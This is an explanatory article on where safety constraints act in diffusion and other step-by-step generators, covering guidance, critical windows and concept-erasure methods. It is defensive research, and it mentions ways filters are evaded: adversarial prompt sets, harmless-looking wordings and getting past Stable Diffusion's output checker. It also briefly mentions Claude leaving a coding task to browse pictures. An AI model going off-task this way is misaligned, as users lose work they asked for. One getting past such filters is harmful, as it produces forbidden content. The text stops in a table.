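# Where in an iterative generation process safety constraints need to act

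## Iterative generation and the ways to constrain it

Most systems that generate images, text or actions work in steps. An image generator starts from random noise and cleans it up over tens of passes, a language model writes one word fragment after another, and an agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. A safety constraint is anything developers add to keep forbidden content, such as nudity, graphic violence or dangerous instructions, out of the result. Because the output forms gradually, developers have to decide both what the constraint should forbid and when it should act, whether during a few steps, all of them, or only before the first or after the last. The most direct evidence on this choice comes from diffusion models, the family behind most current image generators, because researchers can switch a constraint on at one step and off at another and count how much forbidden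 content still gets through.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. The method, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets it out, begins with a process that gradually turns data into noise and then trains a model to run the other way. In training, the developer takes a clean image x_0, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

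x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε

The noise level t is 0 when the mixture is the clean image, 1 when it is pure noise, and 0.5 when the two have equal weight. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and usually a caption, and learns to predict the noise. This also gives a prediction of the clean image, since either one can be calculated from the other with the formula.

Generation then goes as follows:

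1. Draw pure noise, so that t = 1.
2. Let the network predict the clean image, x̂_0, that lies behind the current mixture.
3. Choose a slightly lower noise level s and remix the predicted image and the predicted noise in the proportions that belong to s.
4. Repeat from 2 until the noise level reaches 0.

One round of 2 and 3 is a sampling step. The remixing simplifies to x_s = (s/t)x_t + (1 − s/t)x̂_0. With fifty equal steps, the first goes from t = 1 to s = 0.98, so it keeps 98% of the current mixture and adds 2% of the predicted image. Halfway through, the prediction contributes 4%. The last step replaces the mixture entirely with the prediction.

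The early predictions are vague because the network averages over all the clean images that could lie behind the mixture, and almost any image could lie behind near-pure noise. As the noise falls, the range of possible images narrows, and particular features settle one after another, each within a narrow range of steps that researchers call its critical window. The network also makes a new prediction at every step, still guided by the prompt. A constraint that acts at one step therefore changes the starting point of every later step but does not constrain the predictions made there, so a later step without a constraint can pull the image back towards the forbidden content.

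Many models use other mixing proportions, or train the network to predict a direction of travel from noise to image, an approach called flow matching. Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching*, showed that the two frameworks describe the same generative model when the noise is Gaussian, so findings about sampling steps don't need a separate theory for each. Much of the safety research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022 that runs this loop on a compressed representation of the image, typically for about fifty steps. Developers have distilled some newer models, which means training them to cover the same path in one to eight steps, so the "early steps" of a four-step model may be a single step.

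### Guidance and negative prompts

Giving the network a caption turns out to be a weak way of making it follow one. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. Their images carried class labels, such as a breed of dog, and during training they discarded the label at random for some of the examples, so that one network learned to predict with and without it. Developers of text-to-image models do the same with the caption. At each sampling step the network then makes two predictions, ε(x_t, c) with the prompt c and ε(x_t, ∅) with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them:

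ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. When the guidance scale w is 1, the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction; above 1, it moves past that prediction in the direction of the prompt. (Ho and Salimans use the same rule, but their w is smaller by one.) Raising w above 1 makes the images less diverse, as they cluster around the most typical examples. The resulting prediction is not guaranteed to correspond to any true distribution of images, and Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, call the method a heuristic justified by its results. They add that almost every AI-generated image or video relied on a scale of 4 or more.

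If a plus sign pulls the image towards a prompt, a minus sign should push it away. For an unwanted concept n the rule becomes:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) − w[ε(x_t, n) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

This is a negative prompt in its plainest form. Users need such a device because the text encoders of image generators handle negation badly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a request for a gentleman without a mustache, which almost guarantees a mustache. In practice the user has a wanted prompt too, and the common implementation, as *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) describes it, puts the negative prompt where the empty one stood:

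ε̂ = ε(x_t, n) + w[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, n)]

Multiplied out, the guidance formula is w times the wanted prediction minus (w − 1) times the unwanted one. At w = 4, this is four times the first minus three times the second. At w = 1, the negative prompt drops out. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) explains that fast models generally run at w = 1 and so have no working negative prompt of the standard kind. When Guo and Du applied guidance to a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake stayed and the colours became oversaturated.

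Flipping the sign also has a more basic problem: the push is strong when the image has nothing to do with the forbidden concept and weaker when it comes close. This happens because guidance towards a prompt is strongest when the image is far from matching it, which makes sense for attraction. Koulischer and colleagues argue that a repelling force should instead grow stronger as the image approaches the concept, and that a constant scale also ignores that some sampling steps matter more than others.

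### Noise levels, and which way papers count

From here on, noise level runs from 1 (pure noise, at the start) to 0 (the finished image), so early steps have high noise levels and late steps have low ones.

The papers do not agree on such a rule. In much of the diffusion literature, t falls from 1, or from 1,000, to 0 as the image forms. Ho and Salimans number their sampling steps upwards from noise to image, and Holderrieth and Erives put noise at t = 0. Bacciu's lecture slides, *Score and Flow-Matching*, use different letters for diffusion time and flow-matching time. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) uses both directions, counting down from 1 in its algorithm and up from 0 in its proof. A reader who sees "guidance while t < 0.2" without checking the direction of t may therefore place the guidance in the last fifth of the process when the authors meant the first.

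Authors commonly give the noise level as the step index divided by its maximum, as Kim and colleagues do, even when a model uses different mixing proportions from the simple formula above. For such models, the result is best read as a position on the schedule. A step index of 780 out of 1,000, for example, does not mean that exactly 78% of the mixture is noise.

### Other processes that run in steps

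Most language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the sampler picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. The model cannot remove a token once it has been picked, although it can add a correction later.

Text diffusion models instead start from a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several passes, in any order. Each pass can use context on both sides of a position. In the basic version, a position does not change once it is filled.

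A reasoning model writes a long trace of intermediate work before its answer. Both consist of tokens, but the user often sees only the answer. A constraint applied only to the answer leaves the trace unconstrained.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line. It plans, takes an action, reads the result, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. An image generator can still correct a bad region ten steps later, but an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, take effect immediately.

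### Where a constraint can sit

For an image generator there are four places: the prompt, the weights, the sampling steps and the finished output.

A filter on the prompt refuses or rewrites a request before generation begins. This takes little compute, but a prompt's wording is a poor predictor of what the image will show. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) collected 4,703 prompts written by real users into a test set called I2P. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet two image detectors flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them. Attackers can also search for harmless-looking wordings that a filter misses. *When Safety Collides* (2026) attributes this weakness to output filters as well.

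The most common form of concept erasure changes the network's weights so that it no longer produces a certain kind of content. Its main advantage is that the edit stays in place unless someone retrains the model, whereas anyone who runs a published model can delete the prompt filter, the guidance code and the output checker. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, prefer weight edits in open models for this reason. The edited network runs at every sampling step, but it may not protect equally well at each one. Zheng and colleagues found that when developers train an edit on a fixed set of noisy images from the original model, the error grows as the edited model's own sampling path moves away from those images. Edits can also damage harmless images.

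A constraint on the sampling steps alters the model's predictions during generation without changing its weights, usually through a guidance term such as a negative prompt. Schramowski and colleagues' Safe Latent Diffusion is one example. Such a constraint needs no retraining, and a developer can set its strength separately for each step, which is why most of the evidence about timing comes from methods of this kind. They can handle several kinds of harm at once poorly, since many simply join the forbidden keywords together. *When Safety Collides* criticises those methods for overlooking how the categories of harm interact.

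The last place a constraint can act is on the finished image, which a checker examines and withholds if necessary. Stable Diffusion ships with such a checker. Schramowski and colleagues used a public website to try prompts that they knew would trigger it, and they got the images, apparently without restriction.

The rest of the subject depends on whether a constraint acts during only some of the sampling steps or throughout them. If λ(t) is the strength of the constraint at noise level t, stage-specific suppression sets λ(t) to zero outside a chosen range of noise levels. Stage-spanning suppression stays on from noise level 1 to 0, at constant or varying strength. Kim and colleagues ran the same guidance both ways, between noise levels 1.0 and 0.78 only and over the full range. An edit to the weights counts as stage-spanning, as does a method that monitors every step but intervenes only when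 forbidden content seems to be forming, since it can act at any step.

A longer guidance window at the same strength delivers more total guidance, so a difference in results could come from the timing or the amount. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the window twice, first with equal strength per step and then with equal total guidance.

### Measuring safety and quality

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts whose output a detector still flags as containing the forbidden content. A lower rate is safer. The prompts often come from collections built to defeat safeguards, such as Ring-A-Bell. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful when NudeNet, a nudity detector, gives the image a probability above 0.6.

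The measured rate of inappropriate images depends heavily on the detector. On the I2P prompts, Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, a broader detector of inappropriate content, flagged it, and obtained 39% for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, averaged four detectors and obtained 25% for the same model on the same test set. Detectors also flag some harmless images. At its strongest setting, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the flagged share to 9%, about the same as the detectors' false positive rate, so few of the flagged images may actually have been inappropriate. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticizes yes-or-no verdicts for collapsing many different safety criteria into a single question.

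Safety figures mean little without quality figures, because a generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero. Researchers usually measure quality on harmless prompts, to see how much the constraint degrades images for ordinary users. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, turns both into vectors, and the score is their similarity, so higher is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower FID is better.

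In Yu and Moon's results, the ranking of methods changes when both kinds of figure are considered. During the first ten of fifty steps, their method, SP-Guard, estimates how harmful a prompt is. It then guides only the regions that look unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe images, I2P (%) | Unsafe images, Ring-A-Bell (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.16 | 78.51 | 19.36 | 0.310 |
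| Negative prompt | 14.68 | 72.70 | 24.69 | 0.301 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weakest | 19.45 | 74.69 | 20.65 | 0.308 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 9.97 | 33.83 | 33.85 | 0.288 |
| SP-Guard | 11.23 | 25.45 | 20.78 | 0.304 |

Judged on I2P alone, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion is the safest, but it has by far the worst FID in the table. SP-Guard is about one percentage point less safe on those prompts and keeps the images close to the original quality.

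Quality scores, too, can be safely compared only within one paper. For unprotected Stable Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues report an FID of 14.43, Yu and Moon 19.36, and Kim and colleagues 25.04. Some authors multiply the CLIP score by 100, while Schramowski and colleagues use a CLIP distance, for which lower is better. FID also doesn't always match human preferences. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests, the strongest setting worsened FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 64% of the people they asked judged its images at least as good as the unprotected ones.

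## When the features of an output are decided

During image generation, layout and large areas of colour usually appear in the first steps, and fine texture appears last. A constraint that acts during only some steps cannot easily change features that are already settled, so how well it works depends on when the forbidden content takes shape.

### Why coarse features come first

The usual explanation compares the power of the image with the power of the noise at each spatial frequency. A low frequency is a slow change across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and a high frequency is a rapid one, such as hair or grass. In natural images, the power P(ω) at frequency ω falls roughly as ω^(−β), so low frequencies carry most of the power. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) and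 *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) both derive the coarse-to-fine order from this difference. Increasing noise masks the high frequencies first, so they emerge last when generation reverses the process.

In the mixture x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, the image contributes power (1 − t)²P(ω) and the noise contributes t². Suppose β is 2, and choose units so that the two are equal at ω = 1 when the noise level t is 0.5. The image is then stronger than the noise only at frequencies below (1 − t)/t. This cutoff is 0.11 at noise level 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.1. Above the cutoff, the network's prediction has to come from the prompt and its training.

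Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, directly measured the order in which features form. They compared the error of a denoising network with the error of one that also receives a feature of the clean image. The feature forms at the noise levels where receiving it reduces the error most. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, low frequencies formed first, and each higher frequency band formed at a lower noise level.

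Features with a meaning appeared in a less consistent order. When the model worked directly on pixels, an object's outline appeared earlier and more strongly than its class. Only one of the four image representations that Pan and colleagues tested gave the order of class, then outline, then edges, and it was not the compressed representation that Stable Diffusion uses. "Coarse" therefore refers to size in the picture, and a forbidden concept that shows mainly in small details may form late.

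### An example with two levels

We can calculate the timing exactly if each "image" is a single number. In this example, half the images belong to a coarse class centred at +3 and half to one centred at −3. Each coarse class splits into two fine classes, 0.6 either side of its centre, so the four fine classes are centred at −3.6, −2.4, 2.4 and 3.6. Each fine class has a standard deviation of 0.2.

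An observer who sees only x_t guesses the coarse class from its sign and, once the coarse class is known, guesses the fine class from which shrunken group centre is nearer to x_t. At noise level 0.5, the centres of the two positive groups have shrunk to 1.2 and 1.8, and the standard deviation around each is √(0.5² × 0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.51. The coarse guess is wrong when noise pushes x_t below zero, which happens 0.9% of the time for the group at 1.2 and 0.02% for the group at 1.8, or about 0.5% on average. The fine guess is wrong 28% of the time, because the boundary between the fine classes is at 1.5, only 0.3 from each centre.

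| Noise level | Wrong coarse guesses | Wrong fine guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 0.3 | almost none | 10% |
| 0.2 | almost none | 3% |

The coarse class becomes readable mostly between noise levels 0.9 and 0.5, and the fine class mostly between 0.5 and 0.2. These critical windows differ because the coarse centres are 6 apart and the fine ones 1.2, so the coarse distinction remains readable with about five times as much noise relative to the signal.

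The same numbers indicate that the outcome gets harder to change as the noise level falls. At noise level 0.9, a typical state on the positive side is at 0.3, a third of a standard deviation from the boundary. At noise level 0.5 it is three standard deviations away, and at 0.2 more than nine. The network's predictions make the outcome harder still to change, because once the state is clearly on the positive side, the network predicts a clean image close to +3 and every further step moves the state towards it.

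### What Li and Chen proved

Li and Chen (2024) proved in *Critical windows* that such windows exist for a broad family of distributions. They treat the data as a mixture of groups and consider adding noise to a finished image for a time T, then having the model remove it. If the image shows a brown cat and T is small, the result is still a brown cat. If T is very large, the result may be anything. In between, there can be a range of T for which the result is a cat of any colour, so at those noise levels the subject is decided but the colour is not.

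Two times bound that range. The lower bound is the first time at which noisy brown cats are almost indistinguishable from noisy cats in general. The upper bound is the last time at which every group of cats is still almost perfectly distinguishable from every group of other things. Li and Chen measure distinguishability by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. They prove that for any T between these bounds, the regenerated images are distributed almost like cats in general. For Gaussian groups of equal, round shape, the main term in the lower bound is the logarithm of the largest distance within the target set, and the main term in the upper bound is the logarithm of the smallest distance from that set to everything else. The logarithms arise because their noising process multiplies all distances by e^(−T).

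The general theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each group is strongly log-concave, which means that it has a single peak and falls away at least as fast as a Gaussian.
- The score of each group, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, changes smoothly.
- The fourth moments of the noisy images are bounded.
- The score of one group stays bounded on samples from another.

Li and Chen also assume a perfectly trained model and infinitely small steps.

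The guarantee requires very large gaps between groups. In Li and Chen's own illustration, the groups within a pair are 200 apart and the pairs nearly 30,000. For the small example above, with an error parameter of 0.1, their formulas give a lower bound that exceeds the upper one, so the theorem guarantees no window, even though the two classes separate one after the other. Li and Chen also note that their theorem does not capture features that vary continuously. Turning an orange car red should take less noise than turning it purple, but a theory of separate groups does not reflect that. Degrees of nudity or injury probably vary continuously too, as colours do.

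Li and Chen also tried the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 250 pictures of cars and a schedule of 500 steps, where step 500 is pure noise. They returned each picture to a chosen noise level, regenerated it, and used CLIP to check whether its features had survived. Agreement on the background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490, and agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490. Agreement on colour changed less sharply, between steps 450 and 470, which is slightly later in generation. All three windows lie in the first tenth of the process, or the first five steps of a fifty-step sampler.

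### The general theory, and language models

A year later, *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removed most of these assumptions and extended the argument to text. Its theory covers any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information, provided that each degraded state depends only on the one before it. Diffusion models reverse the addition of noise, and language models that write one token at a time reverse the deletion of tokens from the end. The corresponding experiment for text is to cut off the end of an answer and let the model write it again.

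Let A be the set of outputs with some specific property, such as correct answers to a question, and let B be a larger set that contains A. The theorem concerns an amount of degradation that almost erases the difference between A and B (total variation at most ε) but almost fully preserves the difference between B and everything else (at least 1 − ε²). An output from A, degraded by that amount and regenerated, is then distributed almost like an output from B. The proof has three steps:

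1. Compare both distributions with a third, which comes from degrading and regenerating outputs from the whole of B. The total error is at most the sum of the two gaps.
2. For the first gap, the degraded versions of A and B differ by at most ε. The same model regenerates both, and applying the same random procedure to two distributions cannot push them further apart, so the gap stays at or below ε.
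3. For the second gap, compare regeneration by the full model with regeneration by a model that can produce only B. The two differ only to the extent that the degraded state might have come from outside B. By Bayes' rule and the near-perfect separation, this contributes at most ε × max(1, W)/√2, where W is the probability of outputs outside B divided by that of B.

If B makes up half of all outputs and ε is 0.01, the total error is at most 1.7%. The bound does not grow with the size of the image or the length of the text, and the groups can have any shape. The bound can still be uninformative, because a suitable amount of degradation may not exist. The theory does not cover models that produce an image in a single evaluation, with no intermediate states.

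Language models do not have to decide coarse features before fine ones. Li and colleagues showed that, for the same data, changing the order in which information is lost changes the order in which features are decided. A model that writes from left to right settles each feature where the text first reveals it. Their example for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what it should refuse, assumes that safe answers always open with some form of refusal. The critical window then falls within the first few tokens, where safe and harmful answers separate. The window can also come much later. In a demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude broke off from a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone, and in the theory that window opens when the agent starts the search.

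Li and colleagues first tested the theory on a task with known decision points. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to fill five blanks with one of two words each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They then cut the answers off at different points and had the model complete them, using 10,000 generations. The probability of getting the original answers back jumped exactly where the theory predicted. For the first blank, the jump came when the initial P or N appeared.

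The second experiment used ordinary reasoning. Three small models answered 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, and the researchers resampled each answer 100 times from every cutting point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between consecutive cutting points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, these windows occurred in 42.2% of Llama's answers, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's. In one example, the jump came where the model first wrote the right formula.

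Answers with a critical window were also correct less often, by 73 percentage points for Llama on an easy science test but by only 3 for Qwen on a set of algebra problems. This is a correlation, and hard questions may well cause both the errors and the sudden jumps. A jump marks where the answer became hard to change, whether it was right or wrong.

Text diffusion models fit the same framework. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) gives a procedure for finding the window in the distributions it studies. The procedure measures how well the model's cleaned-up prediction matches the noisy text, then compares that with how well purely random text would match.

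### Direct tests on image models

In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) used the most literal method, pausing the generation of 320 CIFAR-10 images at twelve noise levels each and restarting it twelve times from every pause, for 46,080 restarts in all. A feature counted as settled at a given noise level if at least eleven of the twelve restarts matched the original outcome at that level and at all lower ones. By this standard, the choice between vehicle and animal settled at a median noise level of 0.71, and the exact class at 0.52, after conversion to the scale used here. The broader category settled first, as in the two-level example.

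In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) switched Stable Diffusion from one prompt to another at different points in generation to find out which steps their concept-erasure method should train on. After only five steps with "green apple", switching to "red apple" no longer changed the colour. But switching from "fox" to "dog" halfway through a thirty-step run still produced a dog. Colour may be decided earlier here because it fills a large area of the apple, while a fox and a dog share much of their outline and differ in smaller parts. The paper shows these results as sample images and gives no success rates.

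In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on five models with about 800 concept descriptions. They switched partway through generation from a neutral prompt to one that included the concept, and a vision-language model judged whether the concept appeared in the image. Weather and season were fixed early, and age and gender around the middle, but the timing also depended on the scene. A concept that could be added late in generation when the scene was outdoors could require an early switch when the scene was indoors.

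Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, instead switched the class label on and off. In DiT-XL, an image model trained on labelled photographs, applying the label "golden retriever" only between noise levels 0.7 and 0.2 still produced a recognisable dog, while applying it everywhere except in that range gave a much worse result. In the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the critical window lay close to pure noise. The label changed DiT-XL's predictions most near noise level 0.2, although the class settled near 0.5. The steps at which a prompt changes the model's predictions most are therefore not always the steps that determine the result.

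The test closest to a safety constraint varied when guidance started and stopped. *Semantic Guidance Tuning for Text-To-Image Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that checks at each step whether the model is failing to follow part of the prompt, and adds guidance towards that part if so. With the prompt "a brown bird and a blue bear", guidance that started late still corrected the bird from blue to brown, but the bear never appeared. When guidance stopped early, image quality suffered and the bird was missing legs. Kang and colleagues therefore kept guidance available at every step. They illustrate this with only one prompt, and they were trying to add content, which may be harder to do late than removing it.

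### Removing a feature after it has settled

The evidence gives developers good reason to act early against content that forms early. While that content is still forming, a small intervention can redirect the outcome, and the safety theorem of Kim and colleagues builds on this. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) goes further and claims that layout and overall shape cannot be revised once they have formed.

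That is too strong as a general rule. Prompt-switching tests show when a new request stops working, but in the plain form Mola and colleagues used, nothing pushes the image away from the old content. Görgün and colleagues tried the reverse test, switching from a prompt with the concept to one without it. They did not adopt it as a main measure, because confounding factors made the results less stable and harder to interpret. It is therefore fairly well documented when a concept can no longer be added, but not when it can no longer be removed.

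The measured influence of deliberate pushes declines steeply during sampling but never vanishes. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) compares pushes of equal path cost in eight successive parts of the sampling process. In one model, the effect on the image's average level fell from 3.31 in the first part to 0.70 in the second and 0.019 in the last. The effect on a finer pattern fell proportionally much less, from 0.38 to 0.015. Khilar used an artificial problem with six classes to test a correction that shifts how often each class appears. The correction achieved 79% of its full effect when applied only above noise level 0.5, and 43% when applied only below that level. An earlier, smaller experiment by Khilar on CIFAR-10 was inconclusive.

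A sampler can also return to a point before a feature was decided. In Li and Chen's experiment, adding enough noise to a finished image allows its features to change again, but everything finer changes as well. In the two-level example, returning to noise level 0.5 gives the fine class a real chance of changing but almost never changes the coarse class, which would require returning to about 0.9. For a language model, the equivalent is to delete the text back to a point before the window and write it again.

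A constraint that acts only early does not control features that are decided later. If the forbidden content depends on details that settle halfway through, as the difference between a fox and a dog did in Mola and colleagues' study, the model can still produce it after a constraint that stops at five steps. A developer also cannot simply copy the right stopping point from another model, because the class of an image settled near noise level 0.5 in DiT-XL but almost at the start in Stable Diffusion 3.

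## Suppressing a concept in the early steps

If suppressing a concept in only the first steps is enough to redirect the image, the later steps can add fine detail without interference, and harmless images should lose less quality. Whether this is safe depends on what the model does after the suppression stops.

The most developed tests come from three related methods that compare the image, as it forms, with a stored collection of unsafe pictures and push it away from them. These methods don't need a list of forbidden words.

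### Pushing an image away from unsafe examples

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, place a ball of radius r, which they call a shield, around each protected picture y. At every sampling step, their method measures the distance d between y and the network's current prediction of the clean image, x̂_0. If d is at least r, nothing happens. If d is smaller, the method adds this term to the prediction:

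(r/d − 1)(x̂_0 − y)

The term points directly away from the protected picture and is just long enough to reach the edge of the ball. For example, with r = 10 and d = 8, the factor is 0.25, the push has length 2, and the corrected prediction lies at distance 10. If the prediction lies inside several shields, the method adds the pushes, which guarantees an exit only when the shields do not overlap.

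Kirchhof and colleagues built Shielded Diffusion to make images more varied and to stop models from copying training pictures; they did not test it on nudity. The method is stage-spanning because its rule has no time limit, but it mostly acts early. In runs with a model called Latent Diffusion, it was still correcting 40% of the images at noise level 0.8 and 21% at 0.6, and once it had stopped, it usually stayed inactive. Corrections may be more common early partly because early predictions are averages over many possible images, and an average tends to lie closer to each image than the images lie to each other.

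Safe Denoiser does switch off. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, split the average that the network predicts into a safe and an unsafe part. If q is the probability that an unsafe image lies behind the current noisy state, then:

E_data = (1 − q)E_safe + qE_unsafe

Here E_data is the ordinary prediction, and the other two are the predictions that safe and unsafe images alone would give. Solving for the safe one gives:

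E_safe = E_data + [q/(1 − q)](E_data − E_unsafe)

At q = 0.2 the correction is a quarter of the difference between the ordinary and the unsafe prediction, and at q = 0.5 it is the whole difference. The correction therefore gets stronger as the state looks more unsafe, unlike that of a negative prompt with a constant scale.

This identity is exact, but nobody knows q or E_unsafe for a real model. The method estimates E_unsafe as an average of stored unsafe pictures (515 for nudity), weighted by how close each is to the current image. It replaces q/(1 − q) with the average closeness multiplied by a tuned constant, and skips the push when the closeness falls below a threshold.

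Safe Denoiser applies this correction only between noise levels 1.0 and 0.78, about eleven of fifty steps. Near the end of sampling, the average of unsafe pictures acts as structural noise and damages the details. The identity holds at every noise level, so the early stop is needed only because the estimate is crude.

Safety-Guided Flow, which shares its first author with Safe Denoiser, puts both methods into one framework. Kim and colleagues measure the difference between the current image x and the N unsafe pictures y_i with a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

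E(x) = k(x, x) + (1/N²)Σ_iΣ_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/N)Σ_i k(x, y_i)

The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate that the bandwidth σ sets. The first two terms do not depend on x, so E rises as the image grows less similar to the unsafe pictures. The direction of steepest increase is the repulsion formula:

∇E(x) = (2/σ²)Z(x)[x − Σ_i w_i(x)y_i]

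Z(x) is the average similarity of x to the unsafe pictures, and each weight w_i(x) is picture i's share of the total similarity. The bracket therefore points towards the current image from a weighted average of the unsafe pictures, in which the nearest count most. The sampler adds λ(t)∇E to the model's own motion, where λ(t) is the strength at noise level t. In the image experiments, x in this formula is the predicted clean image.

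Safe Denoiser pushes in the direction of the bracket, so it fits the framework up to a positive factor. Shielded Diffusion fits more loosely. With a single unsafe picture at distance d, the new push has strength (2d/σ²)exp(−d²/2σ²), which is zero at the unsafe picture, greatest at distance σ, and about 5% of its maximum at 3σ. The push in Shielded Diffusion is strongest near the centre of the ball and shrinks to zero at its edge. Kim and colleagues can choose σ so that the two strengths match at one distance, and can cut off the push at radius r, but the strengths still differ at other distances.

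### The critical-window theorem

Neither of the older methods came with a theory of when to push. Kim and colleagues offer one, using a barrier function, a device from robot planning. The function h(x) is positive for safe samples, negative for unsafe ones and zero on the boundary. For this argument it is easier to count progress, s = 1 − t, which runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. If f is the model's own drift, a guided sample moves according to

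dx/ds = f(s, x) + λ(s)∇E(x)

Three assumptions carry the result. The first two apply in a layer around the boundary, where |h| is at most δ.

- **Alignment:** ∇h·∇E ≥ μ for some positive μ, so pushing away from the unsafe pictures always makes the sample safer.
- **Weak drift:** |∇h·f| ≤ L(s)|h|, so the model's own motion changes the safety of a sample slowly, and not at all on the boundary itself.
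- **No return:** after a deadline s_c, the model without guidance keeps safe samples safe.

Consider a sample on the unsafe side, where h is negative. In the worst case, the drift carries it deeper at a rate proportional to its depth, while the push lifts it by at least μλ(s):

dh/ds ≥ L(s)h + μλ(s)

Solving this inequality gives a lower bound on safety at the deadline:

h(x at s_c) ≥ W(0)h(x at 0) + μ∫W(u)λ(u)du, with W(u) = exp(∫L(τ)dτ)

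The first integral runs from 0 to s_c, and the one inside W runs from u to s_c. If the right-hand side reaches δ, then by the theorem the sample is safe by a margin of δ at the deadline. Under the no-return assumption, the developer can then switch the push off.

The weight W(u) falls as u approaches the deadline, so the same push contributes more when it comes earlier. If L is 3 throughout and the deadline is at noise level 0.6, so that s_c = 0.4, a push at the very start counts e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much as one at the deadline. If L were zero, the timing would make no difference. The advantage of acting early comes entirely from compounding, because an uncorrected unsafe sample may drift further into the unsafe region.

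Kim, Kim and Park's conference poster for *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)* overstates this result as "Earlier guidance is provably better." Moving the push earlier raises a guaranteed minimum, but not necessarily actual safety, and the proof has a gap. To gain a positive margin, the sample must cross to the safe side, where the weak-drift assumption also allows the model to pull it back towards the boundary. The inequality there becomes dh/ds ≥ −L(s)h + μλ(s), under which later pushes count more because the drift has less time to undo them.

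A one-dimensional example shows the gap. Let h(x) = x, let the drift be −x, and start at x = 0 with a constant push of 1 from s = 0 to s = 1. Both boundary assumptions hold with L = μ = 1. By the bound, the sample should reach at least e − 1, about 1.72, but it reaches only 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, that the model does not pull safe samples back towards the boundary.

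Kim and colleagues argue that drift is weak near the unsafe region because a sample there must already be nearly finished, when the model makes only small changes. But if samples reach the boundary layer only late in generation, the theorem does not apply to a push in the first steps, which happens outside that layer.

Of the theorem's assumptions, the no-return assumption matters most for safety in practice. Kim and colleagues defend it by arguing that late changes are fine-grained, which is plausible for content that depends on layout but less so for content that settles later. They acknowledge that the alignment assumption is a limitation, and that the theory does not cover some text diffusion models because those models make their largest changes late.

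### Attack success on nudity prompts

The theorem motivates an early window, but experiments are needed to show that it works. Kim and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with fifty sampling steps and three sets of adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity: 79 from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion. They always combined it with a defence that works on the text, either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE.

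*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the numerical representation of the prompt. It first represents a list of unsafe phrases as directions in the space of text representations. Then it leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the rest lies from those directions. If leaving out a token moves the rest unusually far away, that token was probably contributing to the unsafe meaning. SAFREE then removes the unsafe directions from the token's representation, while otherwise keeping that representation close to the original prompt.

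| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
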